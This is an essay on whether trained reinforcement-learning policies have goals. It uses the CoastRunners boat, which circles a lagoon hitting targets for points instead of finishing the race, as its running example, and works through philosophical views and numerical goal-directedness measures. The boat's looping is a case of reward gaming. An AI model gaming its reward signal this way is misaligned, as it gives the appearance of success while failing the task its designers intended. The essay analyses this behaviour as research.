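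An agent can have a goal that it never reaches. In Israel Scheffler's example, which Tugby discusses, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but no mouse comes out. The definition can't be applied to successful mouse-catching because there is none, and the crouching is equally consistent with waiting for a bird. The obvious repair is to say that the cat is after a mouse if, had one come out, the cat would have caught it, adapting its movements as needed.

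Tugby argues that this version has the same problem as attempts to define ordinary dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in certain circumstances. There are three kinds of counterexample, and each can be adapted to the boat.

- **Finks** remove a disposition at the moment when it would show itself. A live wire would carry no current if a device cut the power as soon as anything touched it. The cat would not catch the mouse if its owner produced some salmon just as the mouse appeared. A boat might steer for a moved target unless moving the target triggered a reset that replaced its policy.
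- **Antidotes** leave the disposition in place but block its effect. A pile of uranium can have the disposition to undergo a chain reaction even though boron rods would stop the reaction. An invisible wall around the target would stop a boat that was trying its best to get there.
- **Mimickers** produce the effect without the disposition. A foam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if the sound made somebody angry enough to tear it up. A current that swept everything in the lagoon onto the targets would give a drifting log the same hits as the boat.

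David Lewis dealt with finks by requiring that the thing keep, for long enough, the internal property responsible for the disposition. This doesn't help with the other two cases, which don't change anything inside the thing. Adding "if nothing interferes" to the definition would require saying what counts as interference. A complete list would never end. If interference is instead whatever prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the boat would hit the target unless something stopped it, which is true of any boat.

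Tugby doesn't claim to have ruled out every such definition. He suggests taking goal-directedness as a real property of some complex systems, perhaps a disposition or "power" that is itself plastic and persistent. On that view, the boat's being directed at target hits explains why it would follow a moved target, not the reverse. Having a goal would still be a matter of having a disposition, so this doesn't support the view that dispositions exclude ends.

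The counterexamples are a small problem for anyone who uses such facts as evidence, since an experimenter who discovers the invisible wall can remove it and try again. They are a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to define goals without presupposing any, because the experimenter must already have some idea of what the boat is trying to do in order to classify the wall as a hindrance and the current as outside help. Dennett does not seek such a definition. He accepts that the pattern in anyone's behaviour is incomplete, and that in some cases there is no fact about exactly which desires a person has.

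### Whether everything maximises something

There is a more general worry about treating behaviour as enough. Economists and decision theorists often represent what an agent wants by a utility function, which gives a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for those that the agent prefers. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace restates the principle that, whatever you care about, you do best to assign consistent values to those things and maximise the expected total. Some people have inferred that a highly intelligent system would have to pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this doesn't follow. Applied to a trained policy, his argument goes like this:

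1. Write down what the policy would do after every possible history of observations and actions.
2. Define a utility function that gives 1 for each step on which an agent does what the policy would do, and 0 for each step on which it does anything else.
3. The policy scores 1 on every step, which no agent can beat, so it perfectly maximises this function.
4. Nothing so far has depended on what the policy does, so every policy maximises some utility function, including that of a robot that only twitches.
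5. The twitching robot is not directed at any goal.
6. Therefore, the fact that an agent maximises some utility function does not show that it has a goal.

The construction needs a small correction when an agent can choose how long an episode lasts. Suppose the policy on the loop course is to go straight to the finish, which scores 4 points, one for each step. A boat that disobeyed at the junction but otherwise followed the policy would score 3 points on every lap of the loop, so its total would pass 4 on the second lap. To prevent this, the utility function must permanently stop giving points after the first disobedient step.

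For the circling boat, the function gives a point for turning into the loop, a point for the next step and so on. Someone could say that the boat "wants" to do exactly what it does. If a view based on behaviour alone had to count this as a desire, everything would have desires on that view, and the claim that the boat wants to hit targets would be no better founded than the claim that it wants to do whatever it does.

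### Shorter descriptions and new cases

This invented desire has the same fault as the lectern's. Ronny Fernandez develops the point in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, which accepts Shah's argument but proposes that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. "Efficient" can mean taking the least time and effort. Anyone with a chess program's source code could work out its next move on paper, but would usually do better to think about how to win from that position. It can also mean using the shortest program. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. One that models the whole world and selects whichever action leads to the results that the robot's twitching actually has would be longer and no more accurate.

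The invented utility function is also useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. Fernandez compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. "The boat wants target hits", by contrast, can be written down now and tested on a course that nobody has built yet.

How much attributing an end to an agent shortens the description of its behaviour depends on the range of situations. On the loop course, the rule "always take the loop" is shorter than a program that contains a map, a value for target hits and a method for comparing routes. In the lagoon with 100 million situations, a table giving one of four directions for each would take 200 million bits, while a program that steers towards a target might take a few thousand. Researchers have developed numerical measures based on this kind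 of comparison.

Shah was not persuaded that this would support arguments about dangerous AI. He pointed out that for many people without technical knowledge, the best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry about their laptops taking over the world. His objection counts against the first sense of efficiency, which depends on what the observer knows. It counts less against the second, where changing the programming language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount. Dennett could add that people can predict very little of what a laptop does by assuming "it hates me", and that those predictions are poor.

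Another reader objected that the maximiser model may be of little use in practice. To check whether it predicts a system best, we have to work out how the system would behave and compare that with the predictions, and by then we may already know what we wanted the model to tell us. This seems right for a single question about a single system. The objection has less force when a modest number of tests supports predictions about a great many untested situations, as it does with people.

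### Preferences and mistakes

Requiring a short description leaves one problem untouched. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), consider how to divide an agent's policy into two parts: a reward function, for what it prefers, and a planner, for how it gets from preferences to actions. If the planner may be irrational, many pairs yield the same policy. Three of them for the circling boat are:

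| What the boat values | How it chooses | Original course | Target and finish swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each target hit at +1 | Takes the best route by its values | Loop | Channel |
| Nothing | Always takes the loop | Loop | Loop |
| Each target hit at −1 | Takes the worst route by its values | Loop | Channel |

Swapping the target and the finish distinguishes the second boat from the others, but no change to the course could distinguish the first from the third, because reversing both the values and the method of choosing leaves every action unchanged.

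Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity can't favour the first pair by much. In the shortest pair that fits a policy, running the planner on the reward function computes the policy. A few more lines of code turn this into a pair in which the agent values nothing and the planner does whatever the original would have done. The pair without any preferences is therefore at most a few lines longer than the shortest one. The same is true of the pair that maximises Shah's invented utility function, and of its reversal. Observing the agent in more situations doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that we know what the policy does in every situation.

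The result doesn't undo Fernandez's reply, because a short program that steers towards targets is still a better summary of a versatile boat than a table with 100 million entries. But simplicity can't determine whether to describe that program as a boat that likes targets and is good at reaching them or as one that hates them and always chooses badly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing between these descriptions requires further assumptions, which observation alone can't provide.

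Dennett's method starts by treating the agent as perfectly rational and lowers that estimate only as circumstances require, so it rules out the target-hating boat from the start. He would probably also say that a boat is a target-seeker if it would do everything a target-seeker would do in every situation, even if we describe it as valuing nothing.

Ordinary mistakes are harder for this view to handle. On the loop course, a boat that happened to find the loop first keeps circling, although finishing would earn it more reward. It could want target hits and be getting them efficiently, or it could much prefer to finish but never have found out where the finish is. The presumption of rationality favours the first reading, because it involves no mistake. But the same presumption, applied to one bad move in chess, would suggest that the player wanted to lose her queen. The rest of the chess player's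 behaviour shows that she didn't, whereas the boat's laps are the only evidence of what it wants.

### The boat on its training course

Someone who thinks that behaviour is enough should largely agree with the deflationist about laps on which nothing unexpected happens. "It goes round like this" is shorter than "it wants target hits, knows where the targets are and plans its route accordingly", and predicts the same turns. But the boat in OpenAI's experiment scored well on average despite its fires and collisions, which is some evidence of persistence, though a fixed turning routine with enough room for error might have coped too.

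Even if the boat is persistent, we can't tell from its training course what it persists in pursuing, because hitting a target, scoring points and reaching a certain patch of water always happened together there. Varying the course can reveal more, because a frozen policy already has dispositions to behave in certain ways on courses it has never encountered, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

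It is less clear how far the variations should go. A boat might follow a target moved by one length but ignore one on the far side of the lagoon. Another might follow a target anywhere in the lagoon but circle uselessly in a different game. People's pursuit of their ends also breaks down in strange enough circumstances. Dennett offers only differences of degree, and Tugby leaves open how plastic and persistent a system has to be. If a boat follows its targets in half of the altered courses, these views may imply that it wants target hits to some extent, or that there is no definite answer to whether it wants them.

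## Numerical measures of goal-directedness and what they say of a loop

Several researchers have tried to measure how well an explanation such as "it wants target hits" accounts for what a policy does. Most start from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal is justified when it improves predictions. They have to specify things that Dennett could leave vague, such as which goals to consider, how often an agent makes mistakes and which situations count. These choices greatly affect the result for a policy that goes round in circles.

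### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a record of a system's actions. One is that the system is a device, a rule that goes straight from inputs to outputs. The other is that it is an agent, which has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. They begin with even odds and apply Bayes' rule, so that

probability that the system is an agent = G / (G + D).

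Here G is the probability that an agent would have produced the recorded actions, averaged over all the agents considered, and D is the same average for devices.

The test takes place in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the contents of the cell in front of it and to its own last move. These have 24 combinations, and a device assigns one of four moves to each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible devices. There are only four possible goals for an agent, one for each balloon. Both devices and agents can make errors.

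One of the test cases is a loop. The numbers below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation. Each extra point means the record is about 2.7 times less probable under that explanation.

| Recorded behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
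| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Orseau and colleagues calculate a probability of about four in a billion that the circling system is an agent. They call it a prototypical device because instantaneous reactions explain its behaviour very simply. In their view, "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the wall-follower better than saying it "wants to avoid walls", though they admit the second description is tempting.

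None of the four permitted goals gives an agent any reason to run in circles, so this result is weak evidence against the claim that the CoastRunners boat wants target hits. We could add a fifth goal for which every one of the 25 steps was the single best move, as might happen if targets kept reappearing around the circle. Under the paper's formula, which weights every error rate equally, an agent with this goal would produce the record with probability 1/26. Giving each of the five goals equal weight makes this 1/130, or 4.9 on the table's scale. The device's score is still 18.0, so the odds from the same 25 steps are now about 500,000 to 1 in favour of an agent.

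The result for the loop therefore depends mostly on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that their measure is relative to an observer's background knowledge. They also consider allowing every goal that a computer program could specify, with less weight for longer programs. But if devices are treated the same way, the agent explanation can never do much better than the device explanation, because a fixed amount of extra code turns any agent into a device, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. They suggest also giving less weight to devices that need more computing time, so that this trick carries a larger penalty.

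For the loop course, the formulas put the probability that the boat is an agent at exactly one half, whatever record of choices it produces. The boat's only choice is at the junction, between the loop and the channel, so "it usually takes the loop" and "it usually does what gets it target hits" are the same hypothesis. If it takes the loop on all of 24 visits, for example, the device explanation and the explanation that it wants target hits both give this record a probability of 1/25.

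Now suppose the target is dead on 12 of the 24 visits, so looping earns nothing on those visits, and the boat can see this. The only goal on the list is to hit live targets and otherwise finish. If the boat loops when the target is live and finishes when it is dead, the probability that it is an agent is 87 percent. If it loops all 24 times, the odds are about 400,000 to 1 that it is a device.

### Whether the boat would adapt

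Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, criticise this approach for being unable to tell agents from devices in simple settings with few possible behaviours. They also object that it considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way.

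The main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It usually slides in the direction it chose, and there is usually cheese on the right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice starts carrying it opposite to the way it chooses.

To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues use causal diagrams in which an experimenter can change not only the value of a variable but also the way it depends on its causes. For the boat, a simple diagram would have turns leading to target hits, and target hits leading to reward. The tests would then go as follows:

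1. Change which turns lead to target hits, give the boat a chance to learn about the change, and see whether its policy changes.
2. Repeat this with the boat's turns disconnected from everything that follows. If the policy still changes, it was not changing for the sake of any consequence.
3. Repeat the first test with reward disconnected from target hits. If the policy still follows the targets, target hits matter to the boat for their own sake. If it stops following them, they were only a means.

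The last test comes close to distinguishing a final end from an instrumental one. If the target moves to the channel, the learner on the loop course eventually goes there, provided it explores enough. If target hits stop affecting reward, it stops following them. By this test, the learner is clearly an agent that pursues reward, with target hits as a means.

A frozen policy that looks up its actions in a fixed table passes none of these tests, because nothing the experimenter does changes it. Kenton and colleagues extend this conclusion to trained policies more broadly, counting the training process as an agent but saying the policy it produces "in general, won't be". They treat thermostats the same way. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps following its old rule, so it is not an agent. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different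 thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

This view partly agrees with the deflationist, since it denies that most frozen policies are agents. But the map boat described earlier can have fixed weights and still head for a target's new position as soon as someone updates its map. People count as agents on this view because they usually adapt when someone tells them about a change. If updating the map counts as telling the boat about a change, the map boat should be an agent too, though the table boat should not.

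The answers also depend on which variables the diagram includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If reward is left out, the procedure labels target hits as what the learner values for its own sake. The level of detail matters too. Many learners have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed diagram of such a learner shows two agents, an actor that tries to do what the critic rates highly and a critic that tries to predict accurately. A coarser diagram of the same system shows a single agent that pursues reward.

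MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) add in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the procedure can find an agent in one diagram and none in another when both describe essentially the same situation. For example, the boat that loops when it sees a live target and finishes when it sees a dead one makes the same turns in both diagrams. Its policy is a fixed rule that never adapts if the diagram treats the target's state as simply something the boat observes, but the boat does adapt if the diagram treats that state as part of how looping leads to target hits.

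### How many rewards would make looping best

A different way to deal with the fact that every policy is optimal for some reward is to ask how many rewards it is optimal for. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, consider two ways of picking a policy. One is to pick at random from all possible policies. The other is to give each possible move a random reward between −1 and 1, and then pick a policy that is optimal for those rewards. They define the goal-directedness of a policy as

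(its probability when we pick an optimal policy for random rewards) / (its probability when we pick any policy at random).

A score of 1 is neutral, and a policy that is optimal for an unusually large share of rewards scores above 1. Xu and Rivera also use a version in which the reward is close to zero for all but a few moves. They regard such sparse rewards as simpler, and expect policies that do well on them to need to look further ahead.

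Since these probabilities are usually too hard to calculate, the method is to generate many policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell which way produced each one. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from random rewards, the score is p/(1 − p).

The loop course is small enough that we can compute the score without a classifier. The boat can either always loop or finish at once, so each policy has a probability of one half when we pick at random. For every set of rewards that makes looping better, an equally likely set with all the signs reversed makes finishing better. Each policy is therefore optimal for half of the random rewards, and each scores exactly 1.

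Xu and Rivera's first experiment used 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions, one of which always left the agent where it was. The most useful feature for the classifier was how often a policy stayed in place, and staying more often lowered the score. The next most useful was how many other states could be reached from the states a policy visited, and a higher number raised the score.

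Xu and Rivera use "self-loop" to mean staying put, whereas the boat travels round the lagoon. In an environment with a finite number of states, no chance events and no end, any policy that always does the same thing in the same state must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle for ever. This includes the best policies, which Xu and Rivera describe as travelling to an area with high reward and then looping through it. The boat's trip to the lagoon and its laps there fit this description well, so looping alone is not a sign that a policy has no goal.

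Their results in a more complex environment were inconclusive. They trained policies for Taxi, a simple game about picking up and dropping off a passenger, and found that a classifier could distinguish policies trained on different kinds of reward. They then tested it on other policies, including some in which they had replaced about half of the actions that stayed put with actions that moved. Good policies should tend to stay in states with high reward, so these changes should have made the policies look less goal-directed, but the classifier rated them as more goal-directed than the originals. It may have learned to detect movement more than pursuit of a goal, in which case a boat that never stops circling could get a high score because it keeps moving.

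### Noisy pursuit compared with random choice

MacDermott and colleagues return to prediction. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is defined for a particular utility function, which here gives a number to each outcome. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of noisy policies, from ones that do as well as possible to ones that do as badly as possible.
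2. Choose the noisy policy q that best predicts what the actual policy does.
3. Work out how much better q predicts the actions than random choice does.

In symbols, the score of a policy is

max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where s is what the agent observes, a is the action it takes, and n is the number of actions available. The sum is over all its decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that come up when the actual policy is in control.

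When there is only one decision, the noisy policies have a simple form:

q(a | s) = e^(β × utility of a) / (sum of the same expression over all available actions).

If an action can have several outcomes, its utility here is the average of their utilities. The number β measures how reliably the noisy policy pursues the utility function. The policy chooses at random if β is 0, almost always takes the best action if β is large and positive, and is most likely to take the worst action if β is negative.

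MacDermott and colleagues also describe a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The noisy policy that best predicts this mouse has β = ln 2, which also gives a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the policy's predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

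Since the score adds up over decisions, a longer task can give a higher score. Multiplying every utility by the same number or adding a constant doesn't change the score. If the agent's actions can't affect the utility at all, the score is 0. A boat in a lagoon where the current sweeps everything onto the targets therefore scores 0, because it gets the same hits whatever it does.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets a reward of 10 for being in the goal at the top right, −10 for being on one of the cliff squares along the top, and −1 for being anywhere else. Wind sometimes blows it one square further up than its move would take it. They measured how goal-directed policies were with respect to this reward, and with respect to the most predictive utility function a small neural network could find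 for each policy.

In one experiment, the agent followed the best policy but acted at random some of the time. With 10 percent random actions, it scored 2.4 on the environment's reward and 26.1 on the best utility function the network found. At 50 percent the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90 percent both were below 0.1. The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a fairly good policy, possibly because a noisy policy with a high β avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, while this agent was just as likely to move at random next to the cliff as anywhere else.

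In another experiment, they made the task easier by extending the goal along the edges of the grid, and scored the optimal policy each time.

| Length of the goal region | Score on the environment's reward | Score on the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score on the environment's reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, although it rises a little at the end. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well on a reward is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit when many policies do well on it. The other score stays high because the policy keeps heading for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it well. In the first row, this score is lower than the one for the environment's reward, although the network could in principle have found that reward.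 The network's search does not always find the best function, so its scores are only lower bounds.

### Two policies at the junction

The measure is easy to work out by hand for a single visit to the junction on the loop course. Suppose that a live target is worth 1, finishing is worth 0.5 and a loop with a dead target is worth 0, and that the boat can see whether the target is live. There are two policies:

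- Policy A takes the loop with probability 0.95 when the target is live, and finishes with probability 0.95 when it is dead.
- Policy B takes the loop with probability 0.95 whatever the state of the target.

The better route is always worth 0.5 more than the other, so a noisy policy with a given β takes the better route with the same probability p whether the target is live or dead. If all the targets are live, both A and B take the better route 95 percent of the time. The best prediction has p = 0.95, which means β is about 5.9, and the score is

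0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 + ln 2 ≈ 0.49 nats.

If half the targets are dead, A still takes the better route 95 percent of the time, so its score stays at 0.49. B takes the better route on 95 percent of its visits to live targets but only 5 percent of its visits to dead ones, or 50 percent overall. Modelling B as noisily pursuing any of these utilities predicts its choices no better than assuming it chooses at random, so B scores 0.

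| Share of dead targets | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10 percent | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 25 percent | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.49 | 0 |
| All | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Neither policy changes from one row to the next. B gets its highest score or no score at all depending on which situations the test includes, and a test with only live targets can't distinguish it from A. In the laps OpenAI describes for the CoastRunners boat, the targets kept reappearing, as in the first row.

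The last row looks wrong because B gets 0.49 for looping when every target is dead. A policy that reliably chooses the worse route is as predictable as one that reliably chooses the better one, and the measure counts both. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an optional change that makes the score negative when a policy does worse than random choice, which would give B −0.49. This settles by convention Armstrong and Mindermann's question of whether a boat likes targets or hates them and always chooses badly.

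The score also depends on what the boat can observe. Suppose a quarter of the targets are dead but the boat can't tell which. Looping is then worth 0.75 on average, more than the 0.5 for finishing, so even a perfect target-seeker would always loop. Policy B now scores 0.49 instead of 0.10, because its laps around dead targets could be due to ignorance. An experimenter therefore has to know whether the boat can tell that a target is dead before concluding from such laps that it is indifferent to targets.

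The choice of utility function can change which of the two policies scores higher. If being in the loop is worth 1 and finishing is worth 0, and half the targets are dead, B scores 0.49 and A scores 0. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that any policy that always acts in the same way gets the maximum score for a suitable utility function over its own actions. A utility function that rewards being in the loop is close to one of these, because being in the loop is hardly different from having turned into it. B's score therefore reflects little more than the fact that B usually takes the loop, and is weak evidence that B is just as goal-directed as A but wants to be in the loop.

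Unlike the tests in *Discovering Agents*, this measure can't show that target hits are only a means to points. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect one variable only through another, the agent scores at least as high for the nearer variable as for the further one, provided each score allows any utility function over its variable. So if the boat's turns affect its points only through target hits, it will score at least as high for target hits as for points, whichever is its goal. To tell which, an experimenter would have to break the connection between them, for example by giving points for something else.

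### Whether any such measure is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a system fits the formal model the researcher chose for it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern agents that can't affect the outcome. If a mouse looks for cheese in a grid without any, every route is equally good, so looking for cheese is no different from wandering about. Every route is also equally good if the grid contains a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues would score such a mouse 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in the empty grid. They conclude that all behaviour there is equally goal-directed, so the score does not show that the mouse has no goal.

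Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a low score doesn't rule out goal-directedness, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it does. They describe the score as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. A boat searching an empty lagoon for targets might score 0 for hitting them and still have that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a later measure for language models that adjusts for a system's capabilities, and allow that it might handle some of these cases better.

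Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. Does a mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later? They point out that one can always add another condition to a goal's description and ask which version the agent has. The boat might want to hit targets, to hit targets in this lagoon or to hit targets of a certain colour. If every target it met was in that lagoon and of that colour, it would score the same for all three goals. More varied tests can rule out some versions, but there will always be others that the tests don't distinguish.

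They also argue that the measures become impractical when several agents respond to each other. If two mice are looking for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This would be a serious problem for a boat whose rivals learned to block its route to the targets. It matters less if the other boats follow fixed rules, because they then count as part of the environment.

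Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside a system avoids these difficulties. They trained up to 1,000 very simple classifiers, each on one of two artificial tasks, and trained another program to identify a classifier's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This supports their point that systems can pursue the same goal with very different internals. But it is weak evidence about trained agents, because sorting points into two groups is not much like pursuing a goal, and they looked only at raw weights.

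Their more general argument starts from Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified when it helps with prediction. Several different attributions may then all be justified, each in its own context. A researcher who treats the score as revealing what the system really wants is again thinking of goals as hidden things inside it. They add that "if we probe for intentional behavior, we will of course find instances of it". This is an overstatement, because these measures can also count against a goal. Orseau and colleagues classified their circling system as a device, and policy B scores 0 when half the targets are dead.

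A score can be informative even though it is relative to a list of goals and a range of situations. Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to a view like this, on which the measures are useful as long as researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures in appropriate settings. Given the utilities, the share of dead targets and what the boat can see, anyone who calculates the scores for A and B will get 0.49 and 0. The scores are objective in the same sense as the success of Dennett's intentional stance.

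The choice of situations need not be arbitrary either. Someone who says that the boat wants live targets must also predict that, other things being equal, it will stop going round the loop when it can see that the targets are dead, so they can't reasonably accept only tests with live targets. There is no similar argument for any particular share of dead targets, or for the score at which a boat starts to count as wanting something.

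However wide the range of situations, Orseau's measure and MacDermott's, like Dennett's criterion, would not distinguish between two boats that always behave alike, even if one learned its route from reward and the other came to it by accident.

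## The views that look to training history or inner representation

Several philosophers and psychologists think that two boats that always behave alike can still differ in whether they have an end. Some think this depends on how each boat came to behave as it does. Others think it depends on whether the boat represents the outcome and how to bring it about.

### Past target hits as part of the explanation

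The deflationist explains the boat's turn into the loop by the reward that followed such turns in the past. The philosopher Fred Dretske could have accepted that explanation, because he thought this kind of history is what lets reasons explain behaviour.

Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, he uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse has that effect. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, give another example, a friend's garage door that opens as the day gets warmer. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. Someone could understand this mechanism in detail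 and still wonder why the friend connected a thermostat to a garage door. It might have been to cool the house, to let the dog out or as a joke.

In animals, learning can connect what a brain state indicates to what it causes. Lockery and Stich explain Dretske's view with a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A state of the rat's brain occurs when the light is on, and at first it has no effect on the rat's paw. Then the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After this has happened often enough, the brain state starts to cause pressing. It gained control of the paw because it occurred when the light was on, and on Dretske's view it now has the function of indicating the light. He counts it as a simple belief that the light is on.

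Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sums up Dretske's theory in three conditions. A system's output of a certain type is an action if:

1. inner states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce the output when it is in those states;
3. it learns this partly because of the correlation.

The CoastRunners boat could easily meet these conditions. Suppose a pattern of activity in its network occurs when a target is ahead on the left. Left turns at such moments led to hits and points, so training strengthened the connection between the pattern and the turn. The deflationist is right that the target the boat is about to hit does not cause the turn, but earlier hits are part of the reason the boat has this connection. This remains true after training stops, so a frozen policy can still perform actions in Dretske's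 sense.

Training history can also distinguish between outcomes that always occurred together on the course. The boat hit a target and reached a certain patch of water on every lap, but the game gave points only for the hit. If the programmers had put the targets elsewhere, the boat would have learned different turns, which is a reason to say that its turns are for hitting targets and not for reaching that patch of water. But the same reasoning may go too far. If the game had given points for something else, the boat would have learned to do that instead, so points look like a better candidate for the boat's end than target hits, and the number that the training process receives looks better still.

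Dennett asked why learning should be necessary, when evolution or a designer could also connect an inner state to a movement. The simplest answer, which Butlin gives but finds unsatisfying, is that without a learning requirement thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

*Content, intention, and explanation* raises a different problem. Dretske's theory may work for single pieces of behaviour but not for long sequences that make sense only because of a goal. In some sequences, which the paper calls chaining, the steps fit together without any plan. A boat that steers by a table does something similar, since each move puts it in the position that triggers the next. Lockery and Stich doubt the theory more generally, finding that it fits what neuroscientists know about simple conditioning but is a poor model of human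 thought.

### Learning that is sensitive to what actions lead to

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training compares the probabilities the network gives each category with the correct label, then adjusts the network. Eventually some pattern of activity in it is correlated with pandas and causes the output "panda", and it does so because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but Butlin thinks it pursues no goal. He compares it to a heart, which has a function but is not an agent.

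AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct output for each input. Its answer about one image has no effect on which image comes next. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives only a reward and a new situation, which depends partly on what it just did. To do well, the agent has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

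In the loop course, for example, the first three steps earn nothing, and the boat learns to take the first only because it leads to a reward three steps later. If the discount rate were 0, only the last step would gain value, and the boat would have no reason to enter the loop.

Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if:

1. at least some of its outputs depend on its inputs, and they do so because of a process that includes learning;
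2. this process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and the process functions to promote a specific kind of feedback over a whole episode.

Several quite different algorithms satisfy this definition. Some pass credit for reward backwards, like the table on the loop course. R-Max, which is model-based, learns where each action leads and looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each action over many episodes. It never represents where an action leads, but the destination still affects what it learns by changing that total.

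Butlin excludes a robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze, because it hasn't learned anything. He also generally excludes systems that learn which of several levers gives the most reward when pulling one doesn't change the situation. In the policy-gradient example on the loop course, the boat chose a route once and the race ended after four steps, so its choice didn't affect any later choice. Oddly, that boat would probably not be an agent, but one that learned the same lap step by step would be.

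Butlin prefers to start with actions, which he defines as outputs caused in the right way. On this view, a learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. A policy frozen after training remains an agent, because the same history still explains its outputs. If being an agent instead required the ability to learn, an untrained learner would already be an agent, and freezing it after training would make it stop being one.

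Butlin also distinguishes goals from functions. A part of a system has a function if selection or learning preserved it because of its effects. A whole system has a goal when its outputs are explained by their tendency to increase reward over an episode. The boat's goal in this sense is reward, which gives a standard for judging each turn as a success or a mistake.

This need not contradict Turner's claim that reward is not what trained agents aim at, because Turner is talking about the computations inside an agent. Butlin says his account of goals is not meant to explain what it is for someone to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than from habit. A boat that acts entirely from habit can have a goal in Butlin's sense. The deflationist could probably accept goals of this kind and still deny that the boat wants anything.

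### Desire as what drives learning

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, who was Dretske's student, developed a theory of desire from Dretske's idea that our desires determine which outcomes reinforce what we do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Schroeder holds that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning.

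Schroeder bases the theory partly on neuroscience. Activity in the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system affects action, pleasure and learning. He argues that this system counts as desire because of its role in learning, and that action and pleasure are only common effects. According to a review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he doesn't define desire by its role in producing action, since habits and intentions also make people act. In a 2014 book, Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder extend the theory to aversions, which they identify with a parallel punishment system.

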